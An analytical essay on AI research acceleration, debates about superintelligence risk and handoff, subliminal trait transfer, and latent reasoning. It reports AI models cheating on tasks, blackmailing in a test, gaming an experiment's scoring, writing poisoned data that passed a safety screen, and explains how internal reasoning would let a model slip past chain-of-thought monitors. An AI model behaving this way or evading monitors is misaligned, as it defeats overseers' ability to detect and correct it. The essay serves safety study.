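Nobody has measured anything like a thousandfold speed-up. The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, where METR staff spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 interviewing about fifteen people and studying internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

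The estimate rests largely on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025 this score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got only 1.4.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress has gone from 1 to 2 units a year, AI would account for about 0.8 of the extra unit. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

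Outsiders can't check most of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to avoid helping other developers speed up. That motive is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public with a conclusion and little of the evidence for it.

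In October 2026, by contrast, Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to the news site Decrypt. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and the company credited the above-trend score of one new model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more compute and organisational investment. Yet AI completed 91.3% of code changes, according to Huxiu, although only 11.9% of requests to merge new code went through with fewer than three rounds of human instruction. A lab can apparently have AI write nearly all of its code without making progress much faster.

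On 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to take a different view. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he told the *Financial Times* that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's recent gains and faster releases. He didn't claim that the process runs without people. The lab had released four versions of Gemini 4 between 13 October and 18 November, but these were variants of one generation with different balances of speed and depth. The index is better evidence about research speed than an interview, but it covers an earlier period, and the situation may have changed within weeks. AI may instead have helped a great deal with work that didn't limit the overall pace.

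Progress on particular skills is faster and easier to measure. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on their largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase per year. Public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. This growth does not make research ten times faster every year. Converting a time horizon into a research speed would require knowing how long people spend giving instructions, waiting for results and checking them.

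The same update found weaknesses that matter for Greenblatt's estimate. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing evaluations is a central part of safety research, so for now AI seems to speed up capability work more than safety work. Greenblatt's model begins with a more capable AI, which might not have these weaknesses, but he finds most of the risk in the years before the handoff.

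### Forecasts of a software-driven acceleration

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says METR's findings suggest that full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away, based on a naive extrapolation of the trend. Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, is more cautious. In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), he writes that METR's report made him expect the full automation of AI research considerably sooner, but only moderately raised his estimate of a runaway acceleration after that.

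The second question depends on a feedback loop in which better AI does more research, which produces better AI. Suppose AI does all the research, the number of chips is fixed, and the amount of AI labour grows in step with the efficiency of the software. Let r be the number of times that efficiency doubles whenever total research effort to date doubles. Each doubling of effort requires twice as much work as the one before, but the workforce has grown by a factor of 2^r. So each doubling takes

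2 / 2^r

times as long as the last. If r is 1.5 and one doubling takes 12 months, the next takes about 8.5 months and the one after that 6. If r is 0.5, they take 17 and then 24. Progress accelerates when r is above 1 and slows down when it is below 1, at least until the software approaches the best that the chips allow.

This calculation leaves out the need for experiments. Davidson notes that Anthropic has already got roughly a twofold speed-up from more research labour without running short of compute, which counts against the view that compute strictly limits progress. But a shortage could still slow progress later, which he has always found more plausible than a strict limit. Some algorithms may also work only at larger scales, and researchers can't discover those without bigger training runs, however fast they think.

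In a 2025 paper, Davidson and Tom Houlden guessed that there was about a 60% chance that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that they would compress more than ten. William MacAskill, a philosopher who also works at Forethought, wrote that year that his best guess was three to five years of progress in the year after AI fully automates AI research. He gave a 10–20% chance to much more progress than that, and said he could easily change his mind.

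These forecasts are far below Habryka's factor of 1,000. At MacAskill's pace, a 30-day trial would span three to five months of research at the 2025 rate, so its results would be getting old but would probably still describe a system in use. A law that took two years to pass would be more out of date, because six to ten years of research at the 2025 rate would happen in the meantime if the pace held. Davidson expects automation to make progress two to three times as fast even if the feedback loop never takes off, and he doesn't think society can handle that either.

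## Methods designed by AI systems

As AI systems do more of the research, they will also change what it produces. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that it is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems. It says that with enough compute, this trend could lead to an AI that designs and develops its own successor without people, but that this hasn't happened yet and isn't inevitable. If it does happen, a superintelligence could be built by a method that no person invented and perhaps no person understands.

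Whether such a method is "remotely like current techniques" depends on whether one considers how it works or where it came from. Suppose a language model trained in the usual way invents a kind of AI in which every part has a known purpose. The new method is nothing like gradient descent on a transformer, but it is still a product of current techniques, because developers used them to train the model that invented it and could not choose that model's goals.

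The danger argument can apply to the new system whether or not the invented method is opaque. If the method is opaque and leaves goals underdetermined, the premises hold for the new system directly. If it isn't opaque, they may still hold for the AI that invented it. Better understanding weakens the danger argument because it lets developers choose a system's goals, but here the developer is an AI. If nobody chose that AI's goals, it could still build a perfectly readable successor and give it exactly those goals.

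An AI system may also change the current method very little. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* suggests that human-level systems might begin by building a slightly more capable successor the same way people built them, by training it to follow instructions on hard tasks and relying on that behavior to generalize to situations where it can do more. That would be a current technique by any standard, even if an AI ran the training.

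### A narrow claim and a broad claim

In the comments on *The title is reasonable*, Greenblatt said Arnold's defence of the book felt like a motte and bailey, in which someone asserts a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. The bold claim is that on the current trajectory everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence, barring a miracle or a pause of more than about 15 years. The modest claim is that everyone would die if a company scaled up roughly today's methods, with no better understanding, and used them directly to build superintelligence.

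Greenblatt expects AIs to do so much work before superintelligence that he thinks companies are unlikely to still be using today's methods and understanding by then, unless people have already lost control. He thinks automated research will pretty likely lead to a totally different paradigm, though he doesn't claim it will be safer.

Greenblatt thinks Yudkowsky and Soares clearly mean "current techniques" to include handoff to AI systems built in roughly today's way. He expects this handoff by default, and it is the main point on which he disagrees with their book. If the first such systems were well aligned, wise and reasonably good at forming beliefs, he guesses that things would go fine, because they would develop much better alignment techniques.

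One commenter found this objection strange, asking why anyone would point out that future techniques will be different if current ones look lethal and future ones might be worse. That is a good reply to anyone who finds the difference reassuring. But Greenblatt was making a logical point, that a claim about today's methods doesn't settle what will happen if AI development stops using them.

The same commenter said that of course there would be no alignment problem if somebody solved it. Greenblatt answered that people need to align only the AI they hand over to, and could do so with techniques that would fail on much smarter AIs. He compared this to Claude Opus 4, which was helpful and didn't plot a takeover, although nobody would call that a solution to alignment.

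Another commenter defended the modest claim as important in its own right. In a typical motte and bailey, a church defends the idea that people can feel connected to a deity, then makes extreme demands on their money and sex lives. Here the modest claim is close to the demand. Most people don't know that a huge training run could kill them, and would happily approve one. This is a good reason to publicise the modest claim, but it doesn't show that the bold claim follows from it.

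Arnold conceded that his phrasing had been somewhat "motte-and-bailey-ish". He still thought the book's two conditions required things to be very different, and that further progress on interpretability at current rates clearly wouldn't make them different enough.

### Whether handoff has to work the first time

In the same discussion, Soares considered the idea of having AI solve alignment, given the premise that there is no second try. He thinks people predictably won't learn enough while they can still recover from mistakes to succeed once they can't. The book calls the divide between these two stages the gap between before and after.

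In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of the company Mechanize, see no reason to expect such a sharp division. Their example is Microsoft, which nobody could easily switch off but which also couldn't take over the world. They expect AI systems to pass through a similar intermediate range, where people can notice problems and correct them. They argue that genetically enhanced humans, too, might eventually be able to defeat everyone else, but only after many intermediate stages.

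More time in the middle range gives people more practice, but the last step is still not a rehearsal. A commenter on *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that crossing the gap continuously does not remove the need to generalise across it. Rob Bensinger of MIRI gives the example of a ruler who feels safe from a coup because his general receives only one new soldier a day. Eventually the army is large enough for a coup, and the general's good behaviour with a smaller army is not reliable evidence of what he will do then.

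Greenblatt accepts that handoff is a critical step of this kind. He says people are more or less doomed if the AI systems they hand over to are seriously misaligned, whereas a misaligned AI before that point need not be fatal. His plan therefore moves the critical try to an earlier and easier point, when the AI is somewhat better than people at safety research and people have run their tests on models only slightly weaker. He thinks this is doable with trial and error in roughly the current paradigm, though he doesn't say it is easy or will happen by default. Soares doubts that real companies would get even this step right.

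*On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* proposes avoiding some of these tries. If the rest of the world stays powerful enough relative to each AI system, no single system gets the chance to take over without help from others. According to the essay, avoiding every kind of critical try is harder while superhuman agents work throughout the economy. Handoff makes it harder still, because the AI systems in charge of safety may be thousands of copies of one model, and copies could easily fail together.

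### Could survival refute the thesis?

Arnold says in a footnote that if people survive because they learned useful things, he wouldn't count their understanding as anywhere near our current understanding. Taken strictly, this is circular in the same way as his criterion for "grown" AI, because anyone who builds a superintelligence and survives will presumably have learned something that helped.

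Arnold's reply to Greenblatt conflicts with his footnote. If interpretability advances at its present rate, a company may use what it has learned to build a superintelligence, and everyone may survive because of that knowledge. Under the reply, this still counts as the current level of understanding, so the thesis was false, whereas under the footnote the company learned something useful, so the thesis never applied.

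The thesis is testable only if its defenders say beforehand which systems it covers, because otherwise they could reject any counterexample. They could say, for example, that it covers a superintelligence if an automatic process set its inner workings and no person can read its goals from them, even if an AI designed that process. Survival would then be strong evidence against the thesis. If the chance of survival were 2% under the thesis and 70% under a rival view, survival would multiply the odds in favour of the rival by 35. Arnold treats the matter as uncertain, putting about 60% on everyone dying if anyone builds superintelligence and about 80% on an unrecoverable catastrophe.

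A test that comes only after superintelligence is of little use, which is closer to Barnett and colleagues' objection. They argue that a theory of deep learning is functionally unfalsifiable if it makes no testable predictions about earlier systems. The book's supplement offers evidence from existing models, including Claude cheating on coding tasks and blackmailing someone in a test. Barnett and colleagues reply that this behaviour is distinctly human, while the theory predicts alien drives. They add that a colleague who brings cookies to the office could be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe this without specific evidence.

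A commenter answered that some dangerous behaviour may not appear until AI is much more capable. That is plausible, but if so, today's models can provide only limited evidence for the theory as well as against it.

The hope that AI will solve alignment has the same weakness. Bensinger complains that year after year passes without a revolution in alignment, and that people can always say "maybe next year". He asks what result would convince them that the plan isn't working, how early they would see it, and how much time governments would then have to respond. A company that intends to hand its safety research over to AI should be able to answer these questions first.

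### Irrelevant or insufficient

Clara Collier, who reviewed the book for Asterisk, thinks its claim about having only one chance rests on the hidden premise that present AI is so different from superintelligence that studying it can't teach anyone anything. Max Harms of MIRI replies in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that studying present AI is relevant but insufficient. He imagines astronomers who discover an asteroid so late that there is only one chance to deflect it. Everything people have learned from earlier spacecraft would be relevant to the mission, but the mission could still fail.

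Bensinger drew the same distinction in a reply to MacAskill, who had criticised the book for skipping the period between roughly human-level AI and strong superintelligence. MacAskill considers that period crucial because people could use vast amounts of AI labour then. They would align an AI slightly below human level, work with it to align a more capable one, and so on. If the claim is only that such work is insufficient, he asked, how can anyone be so confident of that? The work would include help from near-human-level AI, and perhaps extra time gained by controlling misaligned systems or making deals with them.

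Another commenter asked instead why anyone should be confident that the work will be *sufficient*. That is the right question for someone deciding whether to allow the project. But MacAskill was disputing near-certainty that the project will fail, and doubts about whether the work will be sufficient don't justify that. He has put the risk of AI takeover at 1–10%, though he also calls the current situation crazy and wants the option to slow development.

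Doing a thousand times more of the present work would be useless if that work were irrelevant, but if it is only insufficient, the total amount matters, and AI could increase that enormously. To remain confident of failure, MIRI's side has to argue either that even with this increase the amount needed is out of reach, or that AI labour adds very little.

Bensinger estimates that the alignment progress people and non-superhuman AI could make while racing to superintelligence is "basically none". He expects slightly superhuman systems to be stumped, have their own reasons not to help, be confidently wrong, or visibly fail to make progress. He thinks an AI too weak to notice that its own preferences conflict with human flourishing is probably too weak to do the alignment work. This comes close to calling such work irrelevant, at least in a race. He also compares the field to alchemists, who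 would be more likely to turn lead into gold if given ten years than if given one.

A commenter on *I enjoyed most of IABIED* also uses the alchemy comparison but is less critical. The commenter describes Redwood's hope as getting from alchemy to a successful first moon landing in about three years with AI assistance. The commenter says people are right to find this very crazy at first glance, but that it seems only moderately crazy after some thought.

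In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, Yudkowsky and Soares discount AI labour because, they say, people can't tell which proposed solutions to alignment are right. Developers who find a flaw can keep asking the AI for another plan until the plans are too complicated for them to find any flaws that may remain.

A small calculation shows how serious this could be. Suppose 5% of an AI's plans are sound, and reviewers approve every sound plan and 10% of the flawed ones. The share of approved plans that are sound is

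0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10) ≈ 34%.

If the developers keep asking for plans until they approve one, the chance that the approved plan is sound is 34%, however many plans the AI writes. If they approve only 1% of flawed plans, the chance rises to 84%. So for alignment work that people can't check well, a better way of checking may help more than a million AI researchers. AI could also improve the checking, for instance by finding flaws that people can then confirm.

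### Many small successions

Collier notes in her review that Yudkowsky expected disaster in 2006, when he assumed that people would craft AI piece by piece. His reason then was that an AI's values would change suddenly and drastically as it improved itself into a superintelligence. That argument doesn't depend on how people built the first system, so if it is right, it would apply even to AI-designed methods that had nothing in common with deep learning.

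Values could also change a great deal without any sudden shift. If each generation of AI keeps 95% of the previous one's design and nothing discarded comes back, the twentieth successor keeps only about 36% (0.95²⁰) of the original. Steps that are equally small in percentage terms can also grow in absolute size. If each generation is 30% more capable than the last on some scale, the twentieth step is about 146 times as large as the first.

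How far an AI's goals drift over many generations depends on whether the changes cancel out. If each generation shifts the goals by one unit in a random direction, 20 generations typically shift them by about √20, or 4.5 units. If every shift is in the same direction, perhaps because the training always rewards the same trick, the total is 20 units. A check that allowed one unit of change per generation would approve every step in both cases.

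Now suppose that each succession either preserves alignment or loses it for good. If it survives each one with probability *p*, independently of the others, it survives *n* of them with probability *pⁿ*. With *p* at 0.98 and 20 successions,

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67.

If each succession works 98% of the time, the whole chain fails about a third of the time. For the chain to succeed 90% of the time, each succession would have to work about 99.5% of the time. The 98% is invented, and nobody knows the real number or whether it would stay the same as systems became more capable.

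Error correction changes the result a lot. If checks catch 90% of failures before the lab puts the new system in charge, and the lab then repeats the failed succession, the failure rate per succession falls from 2% to 0.2%. Alignment then survives all 20 successions with a probability of 96%.

People or other systems might also repair a fault after release. If a misaligned generation has a 50% chance of being followed by an aligned one, the twentieth successor has about a 96% chance of being aligned. But the chance that at least one generation along the way was misaligned is still about one in three, and repair works only while a misaligned system can't prevent it. If repair is possible for the first ten successions and impossible for the next ten, the chance that the twentieth successor is aligned falls to 79%.

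Shared faults could make a long chain much safer than the first calculation suggests. If all 20 successions succeed or fail for the same reason, such as a recipe that is either sound or unsound throughout, then a 2% chance of failure at each step is also a 2% chance for the whole chain. However, shared faults also weaken the checks. If the checking system has the same blind spots as the system it checks, and so can't detect half of the failures but catches 90% of the rest, the failure rate is 1.1% per step.

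| Assumption | Chance that the twentieth successor is aligned |
|---|---|
| Independent failures, no correction | 67% |
| Checks catch 90% of failures before release | 96% |
| Checks catch 90% of half the failures and none of the rest | 80% |
| A 50% chance of repair after each misaligned generation | 96% |
| The same chance for ten successions, then none | 79% |
| One common cause decides every succession | 98% |

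On these numbers, MacAskill's step-by-step plan can work with an unreliable recipe if independent checks come before each release. Without those checks, each added step makes the plan more likely to fail. Bensinger's example of the general is most relevant to the row where repair stops, because after handoff the system that would have to approve the repair may be the faulty one.

### What passes from one model to the next

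Companies already train new models partly on text that older models wrote, so researchers can study a simple case of one model passing traits to another. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, instructed a model to love owls and then had it write lists of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers and trained a second copy of the original model on about 10,000 of these lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards, although no list mentioned an animal.

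"Subliminal Learning" found that misalignment can pass from a teacher model to a student through numbers the teacher writes. The researchers trained a teacher to write insecure code, which made it broadly misaligned, and then had it write numbers. They filtered out numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A student trained on the remaining numbers still gave misaligned answers to roughly one open-ended question in ten, while students of ordinary teachers almost never did.

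The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. It did occur between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, apparently because both began from the same initial weights. This suggests that the numbers contain traces of the teacher's weights rather than a general message about owls, and that only a student with nearly the same weights responds to them in this way.

A short derivation makes this plausible. Suppose that teacher and student start with identical weights, and training then moves the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. On any set of inputs, the teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about JΔ, where J records how each output responds to each weight. If the student takes one small step of size η towards copying those outputs, with squared error as the loss, its weights move by

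ηJᵀJΔ.

The overlap between this movement and the teacher's is η|JΔ|², which can't be negative. So copying the teacher on any inputs, even random numbers, never moves the student away from the direction in which the teacher changed. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so the guarantee no longer holds. The derivation covers one small step of training, so it explains the experiments but doesn't prove that a long run must have the same result.

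In a chain of AI-designed successors, close similarity carries its own risk. A successor that starts from its predecessor's base model and learns from its predecessor's text could acquire a hidden fault that no filter on the text would find. Using a new base model would prevent faults from being passed on this way, but it would also prevent good traits from being passed on, so the lab would have less reason to rely on the predecessor's good record.

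Faults can also pass through meaningful text. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, published in October 2026 by Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a stress test in which they told Claude to write training data that would pass a safety screen and still make a small research model misaligned. They let Claude practise against the screen, and given enough attempts it succeeded, mostly with fiction and role-play. Because Claude was following instructions, the result doesn't show that it would sabotage a successor on its own initiative, only that a screen can fail against an AI that is allowed to keep trying. Even if the AI learns nothing between attempts, a screen that misses one harmful dataset in a hundred has an 87% chance of missing at least one of 200.

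### AI systems as alignment researchers

In that experiment, AI did part of the work of alignment research. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* had reported a more ambitious example in April 2026. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model with guidance from a weaker one. People would face this problem when training a superintelligence, and each generation of AI would face it when training the next.

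The experiment measured success by the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

(result − weak model's score) / (strong model's best score − weak model's score).

If the weak model scores 60% and the strong model could reach 80% with perfect guidance, a method that gets the strong model to 75% has a share of 0.75. Two human researchers reached 0.23 after a week. The Claude copies, which could share findings and submit their methods for scoring, reached 0.97 after about 800 hours of combined work.

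The result carried over only partly. The best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on new mathematics tasks but 0.47 on coding, and Anthropic found no statistically significant improvement when it tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system. Some copies tried to cheat. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, and had the strong model give that answer without guidance from the weak one. The researchers could spot this because they knew what the experiment was meant to test.

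The copies were adjusting the training of existing language models, so their methods are current techniques whichever standard one uses. The experiment also suited AI unusually well, because a program could score every attempt. The evidence that AI can design useful methods is much weaker where no such score exists. METR's staff examined some AI-designed evaluations and found none of them useful. Greenblatt's plan requires AI systems that people can trust on these hard-to-check questions before handoff.

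Arnold also worries about having AI work on alignment, because the work requires an AI to think about how to make a smarter version of itself and how to align that version with people. He thinks the first skill would help the AI improve itself and the second would help it manipulate people. A company could limit what each system knows and does, but it would have to lift most of those limits for a full handoff.

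## A new architecture as a comparison

A "new architecture" can mean two very different things. A lab might rearrange the parts of a network and still train it to predict human text, or it might replace the way the system learns. Whether people or AI systems invent it, a new architecture looks like a bigger departure from current techniques than extra compute or faster research, but it would not necessarily weaken old arguments for danger and for safety the most.

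### Byrnes's brain-like AI

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how brains learn, expects the second kind of change. In *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), he argues that language models will never reach superintelligence, and that somebody will reach it with an algorithm that learns roughly as the human brain does. He cites the cortex, the brain's outer layer, as evidence that such an algorithm exists. The cortex is a fairly uniform learning system whose design fits in the genome, and that one design enabled people to invent farming, science and rockets.

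*Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025) describes a system that learns how the world works, uses that knowledge to plan, and comes to prefer plans that lead to reward. The system would not be a scan of anyone's brain. Byrnes thinks its safety problems would have more in common with those of MuZero, a program that learned games by reinforcement learning, than with those of a language model.

Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics card could train such a system to human level, using a thousandth of the compute used to train language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so this would be about 2 × 10²² FLOP. The run would have to be fifty times larger to fall under the ban on large training runs that Scher and colleagues proposed, and it would be barely large enough for their monitoring. A commenter estimated that a human lifetime of computation takes 3 × 10²³ FLOP, fifteen times as much as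 Byrnes's run, and that this much compute cost $200,000 in 2025 and would cost about $30,000 in 2030.

Byrnes also expects that getting from the first impressive version to superintelligence will take very little research, perhaps 0–30 person-years. The scenario *AI 2027* has it taking millions. Fifteen people could do 30 person-years of work in two years, which is also his upper limit in calendar time. At the lower limit, a single training run would produce the first impressive version and then continue to superintelligence.

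His reason is that language models get most of their ability by copying people, which makes them useful early but naturally limits them to about what people already know. A brain-like system would have to build its abilities from nothing, so it would look unimpressive for a long time. Once it could reach human-level understanding, he thinks it could surpass that level with little more than extra training. He compares this to AlphaZero, a game-playing program that needed a lot of work to match a skilled human and very little more to become far stronger than any human.

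If Byrnes is right, superintelligence could arrive before anyone had put a weaker brain-like system to much use, in a world not wildly different from today's. Shlegeris found this step in the same-world argument missing from Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Byrnes gives reasons for it, but they depend on the method being new. The AI he describes is so unlike a language model that years of experience with language models would leave people badly prepared for it.

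### Which premises he keeps

Byrnes keeps all four premises of the danger argument. The system starts from random numbers and learns its own inner workings, so training is still opaque. Its goals could go wrong if the reward has a loophole, or if the system learns a goal that matches the reward only in familiar situations. He expects it to treat people as a resource to exploit. Because its abilities would grow quickly, he doesn't see how to stop some AI from gaining the power to crush all competition, which would leave no second try.

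Byrnes is more hopeful than Yudkowsky about one of these. Evolution shaped human goals in two steps. It selected innate drives such as hunger, and those drives then shaped what each person came to want. Byrnes expects programmers to write an AI's drives directly, which removes a step. He thinks the part of the human reward system that produces compassion and respect for norms might be dozens or hundreds of lines of code. But nobody knows what those lines are, and he expects an AI without them to be badly misaligned.

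He thinks people would lose the reassurance they get from language models' apparent niceness. Pretraining makes a model more likely to write the words that come next in its training text. People don't learn this way. Someone who sees a man queuing for ice cream learns that the queue leads to ice cream, but joins it only if they already want some. A brain-like AI would likewise learn how kind people behave without coming to want to be kind.

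Human text contains a lot of kindness, and most of it isn't the first step of a betrayal. A model that imitates the text inherits that mix. Suppose that after pretraining, 40% of a model's behaviour is lasting kindness, 4% is kindness that would end if the model could gain from betrayal, and 56% is neither. If training on human ratings removes the 56%, the two kinds of kindness make up 91% and 9% of what remains. The ratio is still ten to one because the raters can't tell them apart. A brain-like AI never imitates people in this way, so it would have no lasting kindness from imitation for the same ratings to preserve.

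This reassurance can also weaken without a new architecture. Byrnes thinks reinforcement learning on checkable tasks selects for success by any means, and so gradually makes the mix in language models less favourable too. He estimates that 99% of their skilled behaviour comes from imitation. In his partly invented example, the chance of a correct proof rises from 10⁻⁵⁰ to 0.1% in pretraining and then to 30% in later training. On a logarithmic scale, pretraining accounts for about 95% of that rise.

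A commenter on *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (Byrnes, 2026) doubted that such a percentage is very informative about safety, because a model's goals may take up very little information compared with its knowledge of things like pastries and capital cities. A small amount of later training could therefore change the goals. Byrnes largely agreed but thought pretraining also shapes goals. For example, a model that completes "I'm cold" with a plan to put on a coat has learned something close to a goal from human text.

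### Whether weaker versions would come first

Greenblatt replied in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1* that a weaker version of any new method would come before the full version, and that developers would probably combine it with language models, so progress would roughly follow existing trends. He expects that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card, somebody would use a far larger cluster to train a system that automates big parts of AI research.

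He also reads the record of Go programs differently. He estimates that each tenfold increase in AlphaZero's training compute raised its play by 2–4 standard deviations, measured against human players. By his reckoning, going from a skilled human to strongly superhuman play, a climb of about 5.5 standard deviations, took roughly 30 to 300 times as much compute. For AI that matches top human experts more generally, he expects only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase. If that rate held for the whole climb, it would take

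10^(5.5 / 1.2) ≈ 38,000 times

as much compute. Better algorithms could supply part of that factor, but they would take time to find.

Another commenter argued that evolution can only keep changes that help right away. If the brain's algorithm contains twenty innovations, each was probably useful when it appeared, so AI researchers should also get something useful from the first few. Byrnes answered that a brain-like system with parts missing would still not do anything that language models can't, and that his estimate of 0–30 person-years starts only once the system can do such a thing. A third commenter compared the problem to copying a modern steam engine, which may not run until the last piece is in place, even though engineers reached the design through a series of cruder engines that worked.

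Byrnes also doubts that adding imitation would help. He thinks a student would learn less if a device in her brain made her repeat whatever she heard. Greenblatt answered that developers only need to find some way to benefit from data about human behaviour, and that it doesn't have to suit the brain's own algorithm. Greenblatt's position seems stronger, since companies have good reason to use the data and language models they already have. But that incentive doesn't prove that a hybrid would work better than either part alone.

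The argument also depends on language models falling short. By summer 2026 they had produced new mathematics, including a result on the unit distance conjecture. Byrnes replied that mathematicians could understand such results within theories they already had, whereas AlphaZero had surpassed centuries of human knowledge of chess and Go in 72-hour training runs. Larger AI proofs followed that autumn. They make a permanent limit on language models less plausible, but they don't show that a model can run a company for years without help.

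If Greenblatt is right, the danger premises may still apply to the finished system, but people would have more time, and weaker versions to study. A hybrid might also keep some of the niceness that comes from imitation, which a purely brain-like system would lack.

### Old alignment techniques on new designs

In his 2023 objections to Yudkowsky, Pope argued that advances in capability usually fit existing alignment techniques, so he would expect less trouble from a new architecture. If an evolutionary search found a better network design, for example, developers could still train it with human feedback. He considered a learned optimiser, a network that decides how to adjust another network's weights, a harder case. If developers had built the optimiser for supervised training, they might have to tune it further before it worked well with human feedback, but Pope regarded this as an ordinary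 engineering problem.

Byrnes replies to this kind of view in *Foom & Doom 2*. He says human feedback works on language models because it gently favours some existing habits over others, and developers often limit how far it can move the model from its pretrained state. If they push much harder, the model produces odd answers that score well, such as repeating the word "bean". A brain-like AI would have to learn nearly everything from reward, so gentle pressure would leave it incompetent. He expects that under strong pressure, a capable planner would learn to avoid getting caught rather than to behave well.

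Pope generalises mostly from advances that kept imitation of human data central. This is a good reason to expect his techniques to work on a redesigned network that still trains on human text, but a much weaker reason to expect them to work with Byrnes's method. Even if a technique still works, earlier test results may not apply to the new system.

Yudkowsky and Soares leave open whether a new architecture is necessary. In *But aren’t there big obstacles to reaching superintelligence?*, a page of the book's supplement, they say that minor adjustments to current techniques might be enough, or that the field might need more architectural insights like the one behind AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the current boom. They think labs are probably on track to find designs with better long-term memory and planning. So a new architecture could affect when their warning comes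 true, but they don't offer it as a reason to stop worrying.

Byrnes sees a practical risk in warnings that focus on language models. Researchers who want to replace language models can agree that those models are unsafe and present their own work as the solution. He notes that they already describe their work with words like "controllability" and "robustness". A law against scaling up language models could therefore push researchers towards the method he considers most dangerous.

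### Reasoning in internal states

Some real changes are much smaller than the one Byrnes predicts. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a summary of a May 2026 report, discusses latent reasoning architectures, which let a model reason in its internal state instead of in text that people can read.

An ordinary language model turns the result of each pass into a token, which becomes input to the next pass. If its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, one token carries at most about 17 bits of information. The internal state behind that token might be 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits. A model that feeds this state directly into the next pass could carry forward far more information, in a form that people can't read.

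A looped transformer is only a partial change from current practice. If it has 100 layers and uses them four times, it can do 400 steps of calculation before it writes a token, with no extra weights. It can still write out its reasoning, but it needs to do so less often.

Developers use readable reasoning in their reassurance arguments. OpenAI calls monitorability a core pillar of its safety cases, which are structured arguments of this kind. One such argument goes roughly like this:

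1. Any plan that could do serious harm takes more steps than the model can work out without writing.
2. So the model has to write part of the plan down.
3. A monitor that reads the text will usually notice.
4. The monitor has noticed very little, so the model rarely makes such plans.

Internal reasoning makes the first step false, so the second fails too. The monitor might read text as well as before, but a clean record would no longer show that the model rarely makes harmful plans. Suppose the monitor catches 95% of harmful plans when the model writes them down and 60% when it can see only the model's actions. If half of those plans no longer appear in the text, the monitor catches 77.5% overall and misses 22.5% instead of 5%, more than four times as many.

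Other evidence would fail less obviously, because it could remain true but no longer be reassuring. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, from March 2026, treats this difficulty as reassuring because a model that can't shape its written reasoning will find it hard to hide things there. A model that reasons internally could have the same difficulty, but it could make its plans internally without changing its written reasoning.

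Behavioural tests would also become harder to interpret. Researchers often learn from a model's written reasoning that it suspects it is being tested or has found a trick for scoring well. Without that reasoning, they might mistake the good behaviour of a model that suspects a test for ordinary good behaviour. They could still watch the model's actions and examine its internal activity, but Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) judge in *Loss of Oversight*, the full AISI report, that methods for examining internal activity are not yet mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere.

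There is little public evidence about leading models. In May, AISI wrote that hidden-state reasoning would severely weaken monitoring if it emerged, and the 25 experts it interviewed disagreed about whether such designs would become dominant. In September, Constantin (2026) reported in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that safety researchers believed GPT-6 Astra did less of its reasoning in visible text. She noted that OpenAI's chief scientist co-wrote the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues, which had urged developers to consider how their decisions affect monitoring.

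draganover cites a report in *The Information* for the claim that Astra is a looped transformer. If the report is correct, at least one leading model does some of its reasoning internally, though it still uses text. There seem to be no comparable public reports about Anthropic's or Google's leading models, but this is weak evidence either way because these companies seldom describe their designs.

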